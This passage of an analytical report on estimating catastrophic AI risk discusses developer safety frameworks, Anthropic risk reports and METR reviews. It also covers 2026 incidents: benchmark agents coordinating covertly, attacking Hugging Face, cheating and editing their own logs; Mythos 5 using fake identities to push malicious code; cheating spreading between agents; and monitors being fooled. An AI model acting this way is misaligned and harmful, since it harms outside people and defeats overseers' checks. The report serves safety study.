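The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about 90% of the increase in the third row. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the measures were to keep the weights of leading models private, prevent users from getting around the models' restrictions, and require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% forecast depends on these measures being in place, but some developers, such as Alibaba, publish their models' weights. It also depends on the experts' predictions of how well the measures would work, and nobody has tested them together.

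Surprisingly, the written test raised the estimate slightly more than a finding that half of non-experts could make a live virus. This could be consistent, because a model that scores so well might also help trained scientists. But the laboratory trial suggests that experts may have given too much weight to the written test.

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' conditional forecast implied a risk of 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters several months later, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups had different members and used slightly different definitions, but the gap is a reason to doubt that people will update as much as their conditional forecasts suggest.

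The two studies also found that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on the written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. These opposite errors would partly cancel in a chain containing both steps.

### How much developers publish

In December 2025, SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%.

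Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways to harm. None of the 12 frameworks gave probabilities or severity scores for its risks, so outsiders could not multiply the probabilities of the stages or identify which estimate they disagreed with.

SaferAI develops and promotes quantitative risk models, and it helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. Its researchers published their reasons for every score, so others can check them for bias. They scored only the frameworks, so a stage model in another document, such as a report on a particular AI model, would not have counted. They also assessed the version of Anthropic's policy from before its February 2026 revision.

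All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Even if they had published a probability for each stage, readers would have had no clear limit to compare the total with.

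## Developers' risk reports and the agent incidents of July 2026

In a risk report, a developer argues how much risk a particular model poses, unlike in a general safety framework. Anthropic has published several risk reports since 2025, and METR has reviewed some of them. In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during tests of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. We can therefore compare the claims in some of these assessments with the models' later behaviour.

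### The structure of a risk report

Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4. This is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic based this assessment on Opus 4's capabilities, its behaviour, and the safeguards around it. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection. Anthropic didn't think these two claims were enough on their own, so it also examined the most likely pathways to harm one by one.

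Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists eight pathways to sabotage. The last two are sabotage of research at other well-funded AI developers and sabotage of decisions inside major governments. A further section covers other pathways, similar to the "any other route" row that an assessor can add to a chain. The report separately covers the threat of AI that automates research and development.

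An argument of this kind can draw on four types of claim:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Tests of coding, hacking and covert action | The next model may be much more capable |
| It isn't disposed to cause harm | Tests that give it a chance to misbehave | It may recognise the tests |
| It has little opportunity | Records of what it can access and how people use it | Access and use can change quickly |
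| Monitors would detect it | Red teams who play the part of the model | A model may find attacks that the testers didn't |

For example, UK AISI tested the disposition of four Claude models, including early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. In one test, it checked whether they would sabotage AI safety research unprompted. In another, it started them partway through a sabotage attempt to see how they would continue.

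To test detection, METR had one of its researchers work inside Anthropic. The work lasted three weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attacks almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to beat the monitors, because the monitors can read their reasoning.

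Anthropic reaches its conclusion by qualitative argument, without multiplying probabilities. Its claims mostly describe separate barriers to sabotage. A model with no dangerous goals is unlikely to attempt sabotage even if it could carry it out, and a model with such goals may still be too weak to succeed or may get caught.

Some barriers weaken as models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic said Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but was also better than earlier models at working around restrictions. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before. When a model's limited ability provides less reassurance, the argument that risk is low has to rely more on the model's disposition and on monitoring. Anthropic also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors created significant risks at this level of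 capability, but said the same standard of work would be insufficient for much more capable models.

### What METR accepted and what it rejected

In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, which had access to an unredacted draft of the report, agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places. According to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, an AI-written summary, METR's main concerns were that the model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence about its alignment, and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone unnoticed. A model that recognises tests could mislead people about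 both its disposition and how well the monitors work.

METR was more critical of the argument about automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR wrote in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A reviewer can find an argument too weak and still think its conclusion is probably true, so this was not a finding that the risk is high.

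The reviews also seem to have influenced what Anthropic published. METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and expected the public version to change to resemble the March one. METR also reviewed the section on automated research and later updated that review.

Without probabilities, readers can't tell how much a disagreement matters.

### Combining five claims at 95%

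In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of a safety case's five claims. Her confidence in the conclusion should depend on whether it requires all five claims to be true or only one.

If the conclusion needs all five, and the claims are independent, she can multiply:

0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

If she doesn't want to assume that the claims are independent, she can add up her doubts. A 5% doubt about each of the five claims adds up to 25%, so she can be at least 75% confident that all five are true. This works however the claims are related, because the chance that at least one is false can't be higher than the sum of the separate chances. The answer is exactly 75% if no two claims are ever false together, and 95% if all five are always true or false together.

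The two methods nearly agree when there are few claims and the doubts are small. With ten claims at 90%, multiplying gives 35%, but adding the doubts gives only "at least 0%". An assessor who doesn't assume the claims are independent needs 99% confidence in each of the five to be at least 95% confident that all of them are true.

Being 77% confident in an argument leaves a 23% chance that it is wrong, but the chance of catastrophe can be much lower. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong, those cases add only about 0.2 percentage points to the total.

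If the claims are instead barriers, any one of which is enough to prevent a catastrophe, all five must be false for one to happen. If the claims are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million. If they might be related, she can say only that the chance is at most 5%.

| How the five claims are related | Confidence if all five are needed | Confidence if any one is enough |
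|---|---|---|
| Independent | 77% | 99.99997% |
| Worst case | 75% | 95% |
| Best case | 95% | 100% |

If the conclusion needs all five claims to be true, wrongly assuming that they are independent overstates confidence in it by at most about 2 percentage points. But if each claim describes a barrier that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, the assumption can understate the risk by a factor of 160,000. A 0.5% chance of something that defeats all five barriers, like a common-cause failure in a reactor, would raise the risk to about one in 200.

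Most real arguments mix the two structures. Monitoring is one barrier, but it works only if the monitors cover the right systems, recognise the behaviour and alert someone who responds in time. If each of two barriers depends on five claims that are each 95% likely to be true, each barrier has up to a 25% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is at most about 6% if the barriers are independent, but could be as high as 25% if they aren't.

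### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

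The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the benchmark scored them, so that they could cheat on it. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. But agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

The attack has implications for several barriers in a risk report. As a group, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do together. The agents also researched ways to tamper with the records of their own actions, which people would rely on to detect misbehaviour. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such changes, all of them small.

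METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though the agents were often unreliable. Their data left out a small fraction of the activity. They also didn't examine a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### The UK test

The second incident took place in late July at UK AISI, which was using seven models to compare two versions of a cybersecurity challenge. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

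In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

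The test conditions were deliberately permissive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that UK AISI had left internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and that the cyber safeguards were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. UK AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because other agents acted the same way even when they had the information they needed.

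The 43 runs of Mythos 5 were not fully independent, because one agent left messages and material in public that later agents found and used. If the runs had been independent, nine out of 43 would be consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 35%.

UK AISI's researchers then tried to find out why the model had done this. In the incident, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulator, starting from an edited summary of the model's earlier work (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real.

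With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models showed the same inconsistency, though for three of them this depended on the question's wording.

An assessor who relied on the model's answers would therefore have mispredicted its behavior. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than any other model tested, and they always supported continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

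The same fault could defeat more than one barrier, because invalid reasoning can lead a model to act harmfully and also make its actions look harmless to a monitor that reads that reasoning. METR's conclusion about monitoring depended on monitors reading an attacker's reasoning. But after a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem justified.

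### What the earlier assessments had claimed

At the time of the UK test, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 was in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". That rating is about catastrophic harm, so an unsuccessful attack on one software project doesn't contradict it.

The incident is better evidence about the claims that support the rating than about the rating itself. In April, Anthropic had written that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task, which is a fair description of what Mythos 5 did in July. In separate cyber tests, UK AISI found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat, and that this had no clear link to capability. The type of behaviour was therefore not new, but UK AISI said it hadn't anticipated the extent or severity of the July incident.

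Anthropic had also based at least one rating on another. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low partly because it had already given that rating to Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and found nothing new of concern in Opus 5. This saves work, but a mistake about one model can carry over to the next.

METR's conclusion from February and March was that agents inside four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the first part, although 700 agents may be more than most readers would call "small". It doesn't really test the second part, because the agents were trying to pass a benchmark, not to keep running while people tried to shut them down. METR had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the attack involved both that model and an internal OpenAI model,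 which the evaluation can't be assumed to cover.

Assessors can also be wrong about what has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, the month before Anthropic published its risk reports on that model. Anthropic didn't discover it until August, so anyone who counted a lack of known incidents as evidence in February would have relied on an incomplete record.

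All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner and had the same cause. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Barriers can also fail together when agents influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which an honest solution would fail, and told them not to cheat to pass it.

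In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Suppose an agent cheats 2% of the time when none of its neighbours do. If two neighbours acted independently, both would cheat in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of cases. If the second agent cheats 44% of the time after seeing the first one cheat, both cheat in 0.02 × 0.44, or about 0.9%, of cases, which is 22 times as often. In a chain of three agents, all three would cheat almost 500 times as often as if they acted independently.

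The 44% may overstate how much the agents influenced one another. Agents in the same network worked on the same problem, so neighbours may have both cheated partly because the problem made cheating tempting. All 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule.

Vaid's other experiments provide stronger evidence of influence, because they changed only what an agent saw. Showing an agent a single cheat that the system had accepted raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. An assessor therefore can't assume that one rate applies to every model.

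Detecting a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents helped more. In the large networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't act independently either. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had independently had a 10% chance of joining the attack, about 120 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. Part of the explanation may be that agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for the board. But agents also influenced each other directly. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it.

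### How far an incident can count against a probability

How much an incident counts against a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the incident is if the claim is false than if it is true. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model rarely takes harmful actions outside its task. She thinks a test like UK AISI's would produce an incident 5% of the time if she's right and 50% of the time if she's wrong. After one incident, her confidence should fall to 66%. If her conclusion needs this claim and four others that stay at 95%, multiplying the five probabilities puts the chance that all five claims are true at 53%, down from 77%. Adding up the doubts about each claim and subtracting the total from 100% puts that chance at no less than 46%, down from no less than 75%.

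But the permissive conditions might have made an incident fairly likely for almost any capable model. If she puts the two probabilities at 30% and 60%, her confidence falls only to 90%. The replays are therefore more informative than the incident alone. An unusual setup could easily explain one attack, but it is much harder to explain why the model continued in all 25 replays after the researchers had added so much evidence that the target was real.

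The incident rate also depends on what one counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds.

| What was counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search | 4 in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 in 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
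| Mythos 5 in the UK test | 9 in 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

These rates cover different models and kinds of incident, but most of the difference is probably because models had open internet access, a difficult hacking task and no cyber safeguards in few of the 481 million transcripts. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, an assessor needs to know the incident rate under those conditions and how often they occur. If they occur in one in 10,000 runs, and one in five of those runs leads to an incident, a company with a million runs a day would have 20 incidents a day.

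Neither incident led to a catastrophe, but that is only weak evidence that "very low" was right. To treat the UK incident as a near miss, as reactor engineers would, someone would have to estimate how likely malicious code in one software project was to lead to a catastrophe. That estimate, like the last step in the five-step chain, would rest mostly on argument.

Tests of other models are also hard to interpret, because two models can get the same result for different reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Mythos 5.1 in one run out of 300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties as its reason for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.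 If an attack became easier, GPT-5.5's rate would probably rise more than Opus 5.5's.

Newer Claude models also recognised more often that they might be in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The explanation affects how much the results can show. If Opus 5.5's 300 runs were independent, seeing no attacks would suggest a true attack rate below about 1%. If the model had recognised the test in 80% of the runs and behaved well for that reason, only 60 would be informative, and the upper limit would rise to about 5%.

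After the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and said this reflected greater uncertainty. The ratings aren't numerical, so readers can't tell whether its estimate doubled or rose tenfold. In June, Anthropic had lowered the same rating from "low" to "very low", to correct a mistake in the summary of the Mythos 5 system card.
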